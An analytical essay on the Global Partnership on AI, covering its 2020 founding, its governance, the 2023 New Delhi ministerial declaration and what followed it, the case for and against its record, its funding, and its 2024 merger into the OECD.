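# The Global Partnership on AI: the 2023 New Delhi declaration, its record and its merger into the OECD

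## How the Global Partnership on AI began and how it worked

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") is an intergovernmental body that fourteen countries and the European Union set up in June 2020. (In EU law, the same letters stand for "general-purpose AI", which is unrelated.) Its founders wanted governments and independent specialists to work together on practical reports, datasets and tools that would help countries act on AI principles they had already accepted. The principles came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, which also hosted GPAI's secretariat. In December 2023 GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi and promised to strengthen its independent identity. Seven months later it merged with the OECD's own work on AI. Whether the merger rescued GPAI or absorbed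 it depends a good deal on what GPAI had been, and its founders had first planned something more ambitious.

### From a panel to a partnership

The Global Partnership on AI began as a French and Canadian idea. President Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, when he released France's national AI strategy. On 7 June, just before Canada hosted that year's summit of the G7 group of large advanced democracies, the two governments called for an "international study group". In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), ministers described a group of government experts, joined by scientists, companies and civil society, that could work independently and become a global point of reference. A small permanent office would support it.

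By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body through which scientists assess climate research for governments. That month Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, argued for the analogy in *AI & Global Governance* (Miailhe, 2018). He wrote that AI resembled climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, and that a panel could give diplomats a shared base of facts before they tried to agree on rules. He also thought the climate panel had faults that any imitator would need to fix, including imprecision about how certain its findings were. The AI panel's mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, went beyond gathering facts. The panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, and its analysis would "guide AI policy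 development".

Canada and France quickly drew interest from every other G7 member except the United States. In May 2019 they put out a draft declaration of shared values, and the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) listed Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union as having shown interest.

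The Trump administration argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, and it refused to join the partnership until May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, then gave the Associated Press two reasons for the reversal (*US Joins International AI Panel*, Manufacturing Business Technology). The first was that democracies needed common principles to counter China's use of surveillance technology, and he said Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition. The second was that a year of negotiation had changed the project, so that it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". He admitted that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, but defended this one as a check on China's approach (*US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, South China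 Morning Post).

Andrew Wyckoff, who directed the OECD's science, technology and innovation department during these talks, writes in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) that the Americans also wanted to shape the new body from inside. He says they backed the OECD as its host and suggested the OECD's principles as its foundation. He also says they disliked the word "panel", because it recalled the climate panel, and that their membership led to the change of name. He dates the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 a year too early, as they fell in 2018 and 2019. The new name is also older than American membership. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) used "Global Partnership" in November 2019, six months before the United States joined, and reported that the plan already had the OECD as secretariat. Most likely,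 Canada and France made these concessions early to bring the Americans in. The plan was still so vague at that point that a Japanese vice minister said his government had stayed out of the talks because the idea was "not so clear".

The panel kept much of its design when it was renamed GPAI. A draft fact sheet from the French government, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, already included an annual high-level meeting, a steering committee of governments and outsiders, working groups, a secretariat and a yearly "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary". GPAI kept all of these with small changes, but its purpose changed much more. Under the draft, participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. Under the *Terms of Reference* (2022) that GPAI's members later approved, ministers had only to welcome and discuss the experts' work, and the partnership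 was to concentrate on applying AI and putting existing principles into practice, leaving high-level norms and policy to others. Some of the experts who joined still expected to advise on policy, and the disagreement was never fully resolved.

The existing principles were the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding standard that OECD countries adopted in May 2019 as part of a Recommendation on AI. It was the first standard on AI that governments had agreed among themselves, and the G20 drew on it a month later. Its first part has five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI systems:

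- AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- Those who build and run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- They should be open about their systems, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can challenge a decision that harms them.
- The systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their working lives.
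- Somebody should be accountable for their proper functioning.

The second part recommends that governments invest in research, support data and computing infrastructure, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change and co-operate with one another. GPAI copied both parts word for word into an annex of its terms, and every applicant had to endorse them.

The Global Partnership on AI launched on 15 June 2020. In the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the fifteen founders promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" and asked the experts to look first at how AI could help with COVID-19. The OECD (2020) announced the same day that it would settle the details of its role as host over the coming days. Canada committed up to C$15 million over five years, according to Science|Business' *Global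 artificial intelligence research council launches*, while the other fourteen had yet to reveal what they would pay. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal deep-learning pioneer, agreed to co-chair the group on responsible AI.

### Who decided and who did the work

Membership in GPAI carried no legal rights or obligations under domestic or international law, and a member could leave by sending a letter. The heaviest sanction was expulsion, which required two-thirds of the ministers to judge that a government had broken with the shared principles. Members also agreed to keep the partnership out of national defence.

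Members agreed on the structure described below in Tokyo in November 2022, and it lasted until the merger in July 2024. For the period after the merger, the OECD (2024) planned a Council, a Plenary, a Steering Group and an Expert Community under a single secretariat.

The partnership's highest body was a Council of all the members, which met in two forms. Ministers met at the annual summit to admit new members, settle the themes for the experts' work and approve any new support centre. Officials met three times a year as the Executive Council, which held most of the practical power. It appointed the experts, passed the budget and approved each year's projects. Both bodies voted only if a member objected to a proposal, which then usually needed a two-thirds majority. Three countries shared the chair in staggered one-year terms, as incoming, lead and outgoing chair. In 2023 these were India,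 Japan and France.

The Steering Committee was the only body in which governments and experts had equal weight. It had six seats for governments, one of which went to an emerging or developing country, and six for experts, including one each for science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations. A year earlier, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), governments had held five seats and the others six. Decisions needed a two-thirds majority, so neither side could win a contested vote without support from the other. But the committee mainly prepared decisions for the Executive Council to take.

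The experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which had about 150 people. Each member government could nominate up to three. People could also nominate themselves, but GPAI accepted its first fifteen self-nominated experts only in 2021. Experts served as individuals and did not represent the countries that nominated them. The work was unpaid. In 2021 GPAI asked for roughly six to eight hours a month, and experts had to arrange their own travel funding.

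They worked in four groups, and two nationally funded centres supported them. The International Centre of Expertise in Montréal (CEIMIA) supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. Inria, the French national institute for computer science, did the same in Paris for the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. In 2023 Japan proposed a third centre, in Tokyo.

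GPAI had two administrations from the start, one hosted by the OECD for the governments and another for the experts, in centres that Canada and France had created. The OECD secretariat served the Council and the Steering Committee, prepared their papers and ran their elections. Members funded it through voluntary contributions in equal shares. Its co-ordinating role did not extend to the technical or substantive side of the experts' work, and every GPAI publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was separate from the OECD and did not express the OECD's views. The OECD could still attend GPAI's meetings as a permanent observer and was invited to take part in each working group, partly to avoid duplicating work.

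### A project from proposal to publication

At a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed annual conference, Inma Martinez, who chaired the Experts Group in 2023, explained how projects came about. She said governments described what worried them, experts decided how to tackle it and proposed projects, and the council then funded the work (IGF, *Open Forum #111 GPAI*, 2023). She also described a farming project she had started when she joined the group on innovation and commercialisation, after Spain nominated her in 2021. It was about saving land and water while feeding ten billion people.

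Under the 2022 rules, a proposal like hers first had to fit the year's themes, which the incoming chair drafted after receiving the experts' suggestions and the ministers approved. Her working group then had to adopt it and send it, along with its other proposals, to the Steering Committee. The committee assembled the proposals into a work plan, which it could alter after consulting the group, and sent the plan to the Executive Council. If the council approved the plan, the project was approved too. A government could therefore help stop a project at this stage but could not start one without the experts.

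Alan Paic, who headed the secretariat, told the same session that France and Canada had historically provided the basic project budget. A common fund, open to contributions from every member, was still being prepared at the time. Partners could also contribute cash or help in kind, under stricter rules than applied elsewhere. The support centres had to tell governments in advance about any significant outside contribution, and a single member's objection was enough to block it.

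Once approved, a project needed at least three experts to lead it, and they could bring in outsiders. Martinez recruited the head of a Japanese agency for agricultural technology, who came to meetings every two weeks. The leads showed working drafts to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council, whose members could comment. The final report needed the agreement of all the project leads, but not the approval of either body. It named the experts who supported it and carried a disclaimer stating whose views it expressed. The full Experts Group reviewed it before it went to the Council. Governments thus controlled which questions the experts studied but had much less control over their conclusions.

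The work was intended mainly for member governments, which hoped it would "help inform their policy-making" in more than one national setting. Some projects were meant for other users. Martinez described one, in early trials in Singapore, Germany and Poland, that let businesses look up which AI tools might suit their problems. Nobody was required to use any of the work, and a report could complete every step in GPAI's rules without any ministry using it.

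### Who belonged

The fifteen founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer* reported that Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain were due to join after the Council's first meeting. Membership reached 25 in November 2021, with Czechia and Israel among the new members, then rose to 29 at the Tokyo summit in November 2022 and stayed there through 2023. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists the other members by then as Argentina, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, Senegal, Serbia, Sweden and Türkiye.

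Of the 28 countries on that list, 22 also belonged to the OECD. The OECD gives the other six as Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. India and Singapore were founding members. Senegal was the only African member.

China never joined. Applicants had to endorse the OECD's principles, which include democratic values, and convince two-thirds of the existing members that they were committed to them. The United States had joined partly to build a coalition against Chinese influence, and Macron had said in October 2019 that AI should not be left to governments "that don't share our common values". GPAI's projects could therefore draw on most of the rich democracies and a few large or fast-growing economies, but not on China, one of the two leading AI powers.

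## What the December 2023 New Delhi declaration said, and what India claimed for it

GPAI's 29 members held their fourth summit in New Delhi from 12 to 14 December 2023. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened it, and more than 22,000 people, over 15,000 of them online, took part in about 30 sessions, according to India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023). Japan was GPAI's lead chair for 2023, though some Indian coverage already described India as chair. India hosted as incoming chair and led the partnership in 2024.

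Ministers met on the afternoon of 13 December. *Agenda GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), from India's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), scheduled three hours for the session. It took four hours according to Jain's *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (2023), four and a half according to the Indian minister quoted by Press Trust of India (2023), and about five according to The Assam Tribune. The session may have overrun because governments were still arguing over the wording, but they also had to discuss GPAI's future, as the agreement under which the OECD hosted its secretariat was about to expire. All 29 members adopted the declaration. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, then briefed the press. Jain could not obtain the text before publishing and relied on Chandrasekhar's description.

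### What ministers promised

GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) fits on two pages. It has fourteen numbered paragraphs and sets no budget, deadline or target. Ministers committed themselves to some things, supported others and only acknowledged the rest.

Paragraph 5 comes closest to promising action. Ministers applauded the experts and committed their governments to "undertaking the adoption of relevant projects", in line with each country's circumstances and priorities. This addressed a real weakness, since nobody had to use the experts' work. But the ministers named no project and each government could decide what was relevant, so a member that adopted nothing could still argue that it had kept its word. Paragraph 11 has the same problem, since it commits ministers to publicising GPAI's work and helping others to adopt it "wherever feasible".

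Two other commitments repeated what members were already doing. In paragraph 2, members restated their support for the OECD AI Principles, which they had all accepted on joining. In paragraph 3, they promised to keep working in their own countries towards safe and trustworthy AI, using regulations, standards or other measures "as appropriate". That phrase was loose enough to suit both governments that wanted AI laws and those that did not.

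In paragraph 13, ministers reaffirmed their dedication to GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and committed to making it a "nodal initiative" in global co-operation on AI. (In Indian official English, a nodal body leads or co-ordinates work on a subject.) They listed the OECD alongside the G7, the G20 and UNESCO as other forums that GPAI should work with while avoiding duplication. They set out no steps for doing this. At the same summit they welcomed a proposal for a working group on GPAI's future structure, as a later concept note records (GPAI, 2024), so they pledged independence before settling who would run the secretariat. In their July 2024 declaration, ministers recalled the pledge three paragraphs before announcing the merger with the OECD (GPAI, 2024).

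In paragraph 14, ministers also reaffirmed their commitment to a more diverse membership, with a focus on low- and middle-income countries that shared their values. They gave no number and named no candidates. The two newest members in February 2026, Malta and Saudi Arabia, were high-income countries.

In paragraph 7, the members backed India's "intention" to promote collaborative AI by supporting projects that would widen access to computing power, good datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds, but no member offered any of these things. In paragraph 8, ministers supported the development of skills, infrastructure and risk management, including in low- and middle-income countries, but did not say who would pay for it or carry it out.

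Paragraph 9 made agriculture a new priority, which gave the experts room to propose more projects on it. The ministers had in mind drought- and flood-resistant farming, better soil and the inclusion of agricultural workers. Agriculture was new only as a ministerial priority, since Inma Martinez's farming project was already under way in 2023 (GPAI, *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs in the Agriculture and Farming Sector*, 2025). Martinez told the summit she was "very proud" that India had put agriculture at the top of its agenda (IndiaAI, 2023).

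The remaining paragraphs mostly acknowledge things. Ministers thanked Japan for its year as chair (paragraph 4), listed the benefits and risks of AI (6) and commended India, the secretariat and the support centres for bringing members and experts closer together (10). In paragraph 12 they acknowledged GPAI's contribution to three international texts from that autumn:

- the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative on advanced AI that produced a voluntary code of conduct;
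- the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety;
- the G20 leaders' declaration, also adopted in New Delhi.

Ministers did not explain what GPAI had contributed to each. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention GPAI by name.

### What the minister said it meant

Chandrasekhar made much more ambitious claims for the declaration. He told reporters that it would place GPAI "at the front and centre of shaping the future of AI", and that GPAI members would work together to create applications in healthcare, agriculture and other fields. Press Trust of India also reported him as saying that members had agreed on a central role for GPAI in AI governance.

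The claim about governance has some basis. Ministers did write in paragraph 13 that GPAI should play "a key role" in global co-operation on AI governance. That need not mean a leading role, however, and GPAI's own terms left high-level norms and policy to other bodies. The claim about joint applications has much less basis. Ministers acknowledged the importance of promoting and gaining access to farming applications, but they did not agree to build any together, and the text does not mention health. Just before the summit, India's senior IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had named healthcare among GPAI's earlier themes, according to Saha's *India hosts fourth GPAI Summit*, and Chandrasekhar may have been thinking of that existing work. By the end of the summit, India Education Diary was reporting as fact that countries had "agreed to create applications of AI in healthcare, agriculture, and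 many other areas".

Chandrasekhar also wanted definitive, detailed regulations in place by the time GPAI countries met in South Korea the following year, according to Firstpost's *GPAI 2023* (2023). The summit in Korea was the successor to Bletchley, not a GPAI meeting. Jain reported a plan for a task force to draft principles and guardrails for regulating AI over the next few months, after which GPAI might hold a mid-term meeting. The declaration includes neither the regulations nor the task force. A small group of members met five times between January and May 2024, but to discuss GPAI's own structure. Ministers adopted no rules for AI at GPAI's mid-year meeting in July.

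India Education Diary listed ten "major outcomes", including "India Shines as Global Hub for AI Innovation". Hosts usually talk up their summits, and India had its own AI industry to promote, but anyone who relied on the briefing would have misunderstood what the 29 governments had agreed.

### Bletchley's risks and New Delhi's

Six weeks earlier, Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They included 18 of GPAI's 29 members, counting the EU.

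Both lists of risks cover disinformation, fairness, transparency, privacy and human rights. The ministers in New Delhi also listed unemployment, intellectual property and threats to democratic values, which the Bletchley text does not list as risks. Democratic values are probably missing from the Bletchley list because China took part in that summit.

The Bletchley countries went much further on the most capable models, warning that people could deliberately misuse them or that developers could fail to keep them in line with human intent. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also said companies building unusually powerful systems had a particular responsibility to test them for safety. The New Delhi ministers mentioned the rapid improvement of advanced AI and the need for safety and security in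 general terms, but they named none of these dangers and assigned companies no comparable responsibility.

Most GPAI members had accepted the stronger language in November, so they probably didn't leave it out because they disagreed with it. They may have expected the new safety summits to deal with extreme risks while GPAI worked on applications. If so, that was an odd choice for a partnership that wanted a nodal role in AI governance. In July 2024 ministers added safety, security and malicious use to their list of risks.

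The New Delhi declaration was more specific about development than the Bletchley declaration. It named the resources that poorer countries lacked and made farming a priority. Its defenders can fairly argue that governments needed an agenda wider than safety, because a country without computing power or data in its own languages has little chance of building AI for its farmers, however safe the leading models are. But the Bletchley countries had already mentioned food security and the digital divide, and had welcomed help for developing countries that wanted to build up their AI capacity. They also included Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, while GPAI's only African member was Senegal.

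The declaration can also be defended as diplomacy, because the United States, the European Union, India, Brazil and Senegal all agreed that unequal access to computing and data was a problem for international co-operation. Its lack of a budget counts less against it because the Executive Council dealt with GPAI's money separately, and the Bletchley Declaration had no budget either.

The declaration's lack of commitments that anyone could check is harder to excuse. Ministers could have asked each government to report at the next summit which GPAI projects it had adopted. This would have required almost nothing of them and made paragraph 5 a real commitment. The Bletchley countries attached no money, but they at least agreed on a defined task, building shared evidence about the risks of the most capable models. The New Delhi text worked better as a mandate for India's year as chair, so it is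 fair to look at what India and GPAI did with it.

### What happened to the plans for computing and data

India called its plan for sharing resources Collaborative AI for Global Partnership, or CAIGP. One session at the December summit was to cover how governments could pool resources for AI through bodies such as GPAI. In July 2024 the organisers were still looking for a way to do this. NeGD's *Agenda Global IndiaAI Summit 2024* (2024) describes that month's session on CAIGP as an effort to identify "institutional mechanisms" for widening access.

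Speakers from Nvidia, AMD and Amazon's cloud business joined that session. GPAI's report on the meeting (2024) recorded much agreement that access was unequal, but no offer of computing time or data from any of these speakers. Mathieu Marcotte, a director at the Montreal support centre, complained of a gap between the solutions people agreed on and what they put into practice, which he blamed on political unwillingness and too little support for developing countries. In March 2024 India's government approved a $1.25 billion national AI programme for the country's own needs, with computing capacity as one of its seven parts.

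After that, GPAI treated the problem mainly as something to study. In the declaration from their December 2024 summit in Belgrade, ministers promised further analysis of ways to close the gaps in infrastructure and data (GPAI, 2024). In February 2026 they discussed new live data on countries' computing capacity, according to the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026). Governments can use such data to see who has computing power, but it does not increase anyone's supply. Neither document mentions a shared pool of computing or datasets.

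The idea of sharing resources also moved to another forum. India hosted a much larger AI Impact Summit that same month. Its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, takes note of a charter to promote access to basic AI resources. The charter is voluntary and non-binding and does not belong to GPAI.

### What happened to agriculture

India moved faster on farming. It held a domestic consultation on 26 March 2024 and an online international meeting on 3 April, which drew 95 people from 24 countries, according to the *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2025) from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Participants split into three 40-minute sessions on crop productivity, markets and finance, and farming in a changing climate.

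Participants described how advisers in Colombia had used satellite images to guide farmers on fertiliser and reported a 30 per cent cut in its use. A project in Kenya combined data in local languages on yields, farm boundaries and weather to help farmers make decisions. Participants also identified obstacles: small farmers had little incentive to share their data, and agencies in different countries risked duplicating one another's work.

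A key objective of the meeting was to assemble a repository of AI tools for farming, to which partners around the world could contribute. This would have been modest but useful, and it fitted the plan for shared resources. At the July summit, GPAI held another session on agriculture, where speakers discussed India's farm databases, credit for farmers and a pest-control app that had reached about 116,000 Indian cotton growers. The app came from Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit, not from GPAI. GPAI's account of the session does not mention the repository.

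Chandrasekhar had also promised work on healthcare, although nothing in the declaration supported that promise. India held a consultation on 3 June 2024 to inform a GPAI meeting on health (GPAI, 2024). At that meeting in July, an adviser from the World Health Organization spoke of eventually writing an AI "playbook". GPAI's account of the discussion mentions no application that members had built together.

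Agriculture stayed on the agenda after India's term ended. Ministers kept it among the subjects for analysis in Belgrade, and in February 2026 they listed the effects of AI on farming as a future area of work. The Dutch government and the OECD ran a session on food systems at the AI Impact Summit (OECD, 2026). More than two years after ministers had embraced the subject in New Delhi, the OECD's account of that session was still proposing that GPAI "could take next steps" by examining where AI was already delivering results in farming and how to spread the benefits.

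## Did GPAI achieve much? The case for and the case against

GPAI's experts did far more than the farming and health meetings of India's year as chair suggest. Over four years they wrote reports and guides on subjects from drug discovery to workers' rights, built a few working tools, and came to believe governments were acting on some of their advice. Andrew Wyckoff, the former OECD director, thinks they produced little of use. Both sides had a stake in the answer, and they judged GPAI partly by different standards because they disagreed about what it was for.

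### The case that GPAI delivered

GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), published shortly before the New Delhi summit, says the experts delivered 18 projects that year. In her opening letter, their chair, Inma Martinez, wrote that experts had presented some of their solutions to the US Congress and the European Commission, and that governments had incorporated some into "Executive Orders and AI directives". She didn't name the orders or directives.

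Martinez could also point to GPAI's speed. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the United States asked her for a quick analysis of what generative AI would change. She called the support centres and working-group chairs together in January, and on 15 May 2023 the experts held an open meeting where governments could question them directly. Four days later, the G7 summit opened in Hiroshima, where the leaders called on GPAI to support their new process on advanced AI with practical projects. This was probably due more to Japan chairing both the G7 and GPAI that year than to the experts' meeting, though the experts credited the meeting. Still, the request showed that seven governments had confidence in GPAI when they could have relied on the OECD alone.

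GPAI's 2022 *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* describes the experts' earlier work. They and their student interviewers collected 140 case studies of AI in workplaces across more than 15 countries. Another group worked with 12 partner organisations in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania to write guides to "data justice", meaning fair treatment of the communities that data describes. A third project explored how data trusts, which manage data on behalf of other people, might help cyclists in London, small farmers in India and climate migrants in Peru.

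CEIMIA, the Montreal support centre, reported in its *Activity Report* that by the end of March 2024 it had put more than C$3.5 million of seed money into 28 projects and obtained over C$7.7 million from others. The projects had produced 50 deliverables, 34 of which the centre classed as "real-world, applied". It had also worked with 23 governments. This was a respectable amount of work for a small staff and unpaid experts.

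These numbers need careful reading because the people who compiled them wanted support. The experts were asking governments to adopt and pay for their projects, and CEIMIA listed new funding among its top priorities for the following year. CEIMIA's totals also include its own projects as well as GPAI's. The 18 projects "delivered" in 2023 can't all have been finished, since 13 projects from that year's plan continued into 2024, and Martinez herself described 18 solutions as "in our pipeline".

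A bigger problem is that the experts' 2022 review defined a project's impact as what it had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the UN's development goals. A report could score well on all of these even if no official read it. CEIMIA did better by counting the adoption of its outputs as a measure of impact, but its headline totals are still mostly about money and volume.

### Wyckoff's case against

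Writing for Brookings in September 2024, Wyckoff calls GPAI "the right idea at the right time" and blames its failure on how Canada and France set it up. He argues that they wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, so they had their centres in Montreal and Paris organise all the substantive work. Other members and the OECD had no clear way to contribute and came to see GPAI as belonging to its founders.

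CEIMIA's own report supports Wyckoff on this. One of the centre's five strategic objectives was to showcase the AI sectors of Quebec and Canada, and 56 per cent of the projects it supported actively involved Canadian experts or organisations. Canada was paying, so it could reasonably expect something in return. But CEIMIA also served a partnership of 29 members, and the other 28 had no reason to want it to promote Montreal. Wyckoff overstates the founders' control, though, because the Executive Council could have refused any project that too obviously served Canada or France.

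His second complaint is about money. GPAI's founders attracted members by letting them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The need for a proper budget became clear only slowly, and by then, he writes, financial uncertainty had caused frequent staff turnover and the loss of the partnership's early momentum.

Wyckoff considers GPAI's confused mission its most fundamental fault. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that the experts supply technical tools for policies made elsewhere. He says this frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own network of experts produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking AI incidents.

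Wyckoff had led the OECD department that did this work, so he was praising his former colleagues and defending a merger that put them in charge. His conclusion that few of the GPAI experts' projects were useful is a competitor's opinion, and he doesn't examine a single project to support it. His account of GPAI's structure and money deserves more trust, because he saw both up close and GPAI's own records support much of it.

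He does credit GPAI with nearly doubling its membership, which he calls its "most demonstrable success". Bringing India, Brazil, Argentina and Senegal into a partnership based on the OECD's principles was a diplomatic achievement. But the growth had stopped well before the merger, and membership measures a body's appeal to governments, not whether they use its work.

### One proposal, from report to law

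The GPAI work most likely to have had real influence came from a project on social media. Its experts first urged platforms to study whether their recommendation systems pushed users towards terrorist and violent content. When generative AI took off, they turned to the problem of telling machine-made content from human work. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues published the group's main recommendation in July 2023, in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*.

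They proposed that any organisation building a generator should have to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting its output before the public could use the generator, and then make the tool publicly available. They reasoned that the company behind a generator, unlike outsiders, can hide a statistical pattern, or watermark, in everything the system produces. It can also keep a private log of the output and compare any suspicious text with the log, much as a plagiarism checker does.

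The proposal then reached some important people. Two of the project's members, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified to a US Senate committee in July 2023, at a hearing where much of the discussion was about identifying AI-generated content. In October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department to review detection and labelling methods and draw up guidance. The order did not legally require companies to provide detectors, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Senators would probably have invited Bengio and Russell even without GPAI, because they were among the most famous AI researchers in the world.

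The European Union went much further. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make sure it is detectable as artificial. This puts responsibility on the provider, as the GPAI group had wanted, but the law is weaker than the proposal in several ways:

- Article 50(2) does not require a company to demonstrate a working detector before releasing its system.
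- It does not require the company to give the public a detector.
- Its standard of reliability applies only as far as is technically feasible, and takes account of cost.
- It exempts systems that only help with standard editing or make no substantial change to what the user supplied.

The GPAI group's claim to have influenced Article 50(2) grew stronger over time. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) wrote that their proposal, "along with some allied efforts", had been influential in shaping the new rules. By 2025, in the OECD's *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, the group was writing that its argument "was incorporated into the EU's AI Act". Its evidence there was the wording of Article 50(2), which resembles the proposal but can't establish that lawmakers took it from GPAI.

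They could have got it elsewhere. The European Commission's 2021 first draft of the AI Act already required people to disclose deepfakes. Leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to develop watermarks or similar methods, and an industry coalition was promoting C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content came from. The dates also cast doubt on Martinez's claim about "AI directives", at least if she meant the AI Act. Her letter appeared in November 2023, and EU negotiators didn't reach political agreement on the Act until December.

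The proposal may well have helped, since it was specific, appeared while the Act was still under negotiation, and came from people whom officials took seriously. GPAI was likely one of several influences on the EU's rule, which would be a good result for a small volunteer project. But the resemblance between the proposal and the rule is not enough to show that the EU incorporated GPAI's argument.

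The OECD's definition of an AI system is a clearer example of uptake. The AI Act's definition follows it very closely, and EU lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that they wanted to stay aligned with the work of international organisations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, also cites the journal version of the detection paper. Bengio chairs that review and co-wrote the paper, so the citation is not much of an independent endorsement.

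Few other projects left as much evidence to follow. The strongest is probably the online portal that matches small businesses with AI suppliers, built with technical support from the national programme AI Singapore. According to GPAI's 2022 review, France, Germany, Poland and Singapore had field-tested it. That is direct use by governments, which is more than most advisory bodies can show after two years. Yet nearly a year later Martinez was still describing early trials, and she did not mention France. A field test is also weak evidence of how many firms found a supplier they would otherwise have missed.

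### How much money GPAI had, and who controlled it

GPAI's secretariat had little money. Contributions were voluntary, and even if all 29 members had paid €54,000 a year, it would have received only about €1.6 million. Wyckoff thinks a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the secretariat's budget didn't pay for the support centres. Canada had separately pledged up to C$15 million over five years, or roughly US$2.2 million a year, and CEIMIA obtained perhaps US$1.5 million to US$2 million a year from others. Adding the secretariat's maximum budget brings the total to between US$5 million and US$6 million a year, excluding any money from France. This estimate is generous, because it treats pledges as spending and includes money for CEIMIA's own projects. Even so, it suggests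 that GPAI's resources were not hopelessly small for its aims. The difficulty was that nobody could rely on the money from year to year or move it to where it was most useful.

The experts' plan for 2024 had 25 projects. Twelve were new, and all of those needed money beyond the basic project funding from Canada and France. One of the new projects would have co-ordinated access to computing power, which ministers were about to endorse in New Delhi. GPAI had no common budget with which to start the project itself, so the experts offered it for immediate adoption by any government willing to support it.

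Wyckoff has an explanation for this. He says it is "nearly impossible" for a government to give money to another government's centre. CEIMIA's accounts of its funding seem to contradict him. The centre lists C$3.3 million from the United Kingdom for work on data justice and data trusts, C$2.1 million over three years, also from the UK, for a database to support carbon neutrality, and C$1.5 million from Singapore for privacy technology. These make up about four-fifths of the outside support it itemises. (The items add up to some C$8.6 million, a little more than the total CEIMIA gives.)

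It isn't clear how much of this was cash that passed through Montreal. CEIMIA says the total came from "additional funding or partnerships", and it counts a contribution of either funds or resources as a partnership. In 2022 the experts wrote of "significant funding" from the UK for the carbon project, which sounds like cash. Singapore's share is harder to classify, because its government agency for digital development was a partner in the privacy work and may have contributed staff or technology. British institutions such as the Alan Turing Institute took part in the data justice project, so some of the UK's money may have stayed in Britain.

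Even if all the money was cash, Wyckoff is only partly wrong. CEIMIA is a non-profit, which probably made it easier to support than Inria, a French state institute. Britain and Singapore were also backing particular projects that interested them. Funding a project is much easier to justify to a finance ministry than paying another country's rent and salaries, but it left GPAI no reserve for work that lacked a rich sponsor.

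### Whether policy advice was ever the job

Critics and defenders of GPAI's experts can each support their case by choosing the view of GPAI's task that suits them. A report recommending new laws, however good, was outside its remit if the task was to build practical tools, and a portal for small businesses was a sideline if the task was to advise.

The governments' position was fairly consistent. GPAI's terms left high-level policy to other bodies, and Macron told the experts at the 2021 Paris summit that "it will then be up to us to decide on collective rules". But he also told them that heads of government were counting on them to help find the way. Governments could keep the decisions for themselves and still want advice, so an expert who heard that speech could reasonably have concluded that GPAI's experts should draft recommendations.

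In their 2022 review, the experts made 12 recommendations to member governments, on matters including data protection law, workers' rights to participate in decisions about AI, and public investment in institutions that share data. Most were too cautious to be much use. Ten of the 12 asked governments to "consider" something, and one asked them to consider the merits of "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", when the EU had already been working on its AI Act for well over a year. Joanna Shields, the experts' chair until that year, urged governments to trust the experts and listen to them, which they might have done more readily if the advice had been more definite.

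The detection proposal specified who should have to do what, and when, and it has the best claim of any GPAI work to have affected a law. It was also the sort of policy advice that several governments had said GPAI should leave to others. This counts against the idea that the experts failed because they strayed from practical projects. They may have been most useful when they ignored that restriction and gave lawmakers a specific proposal to debate.

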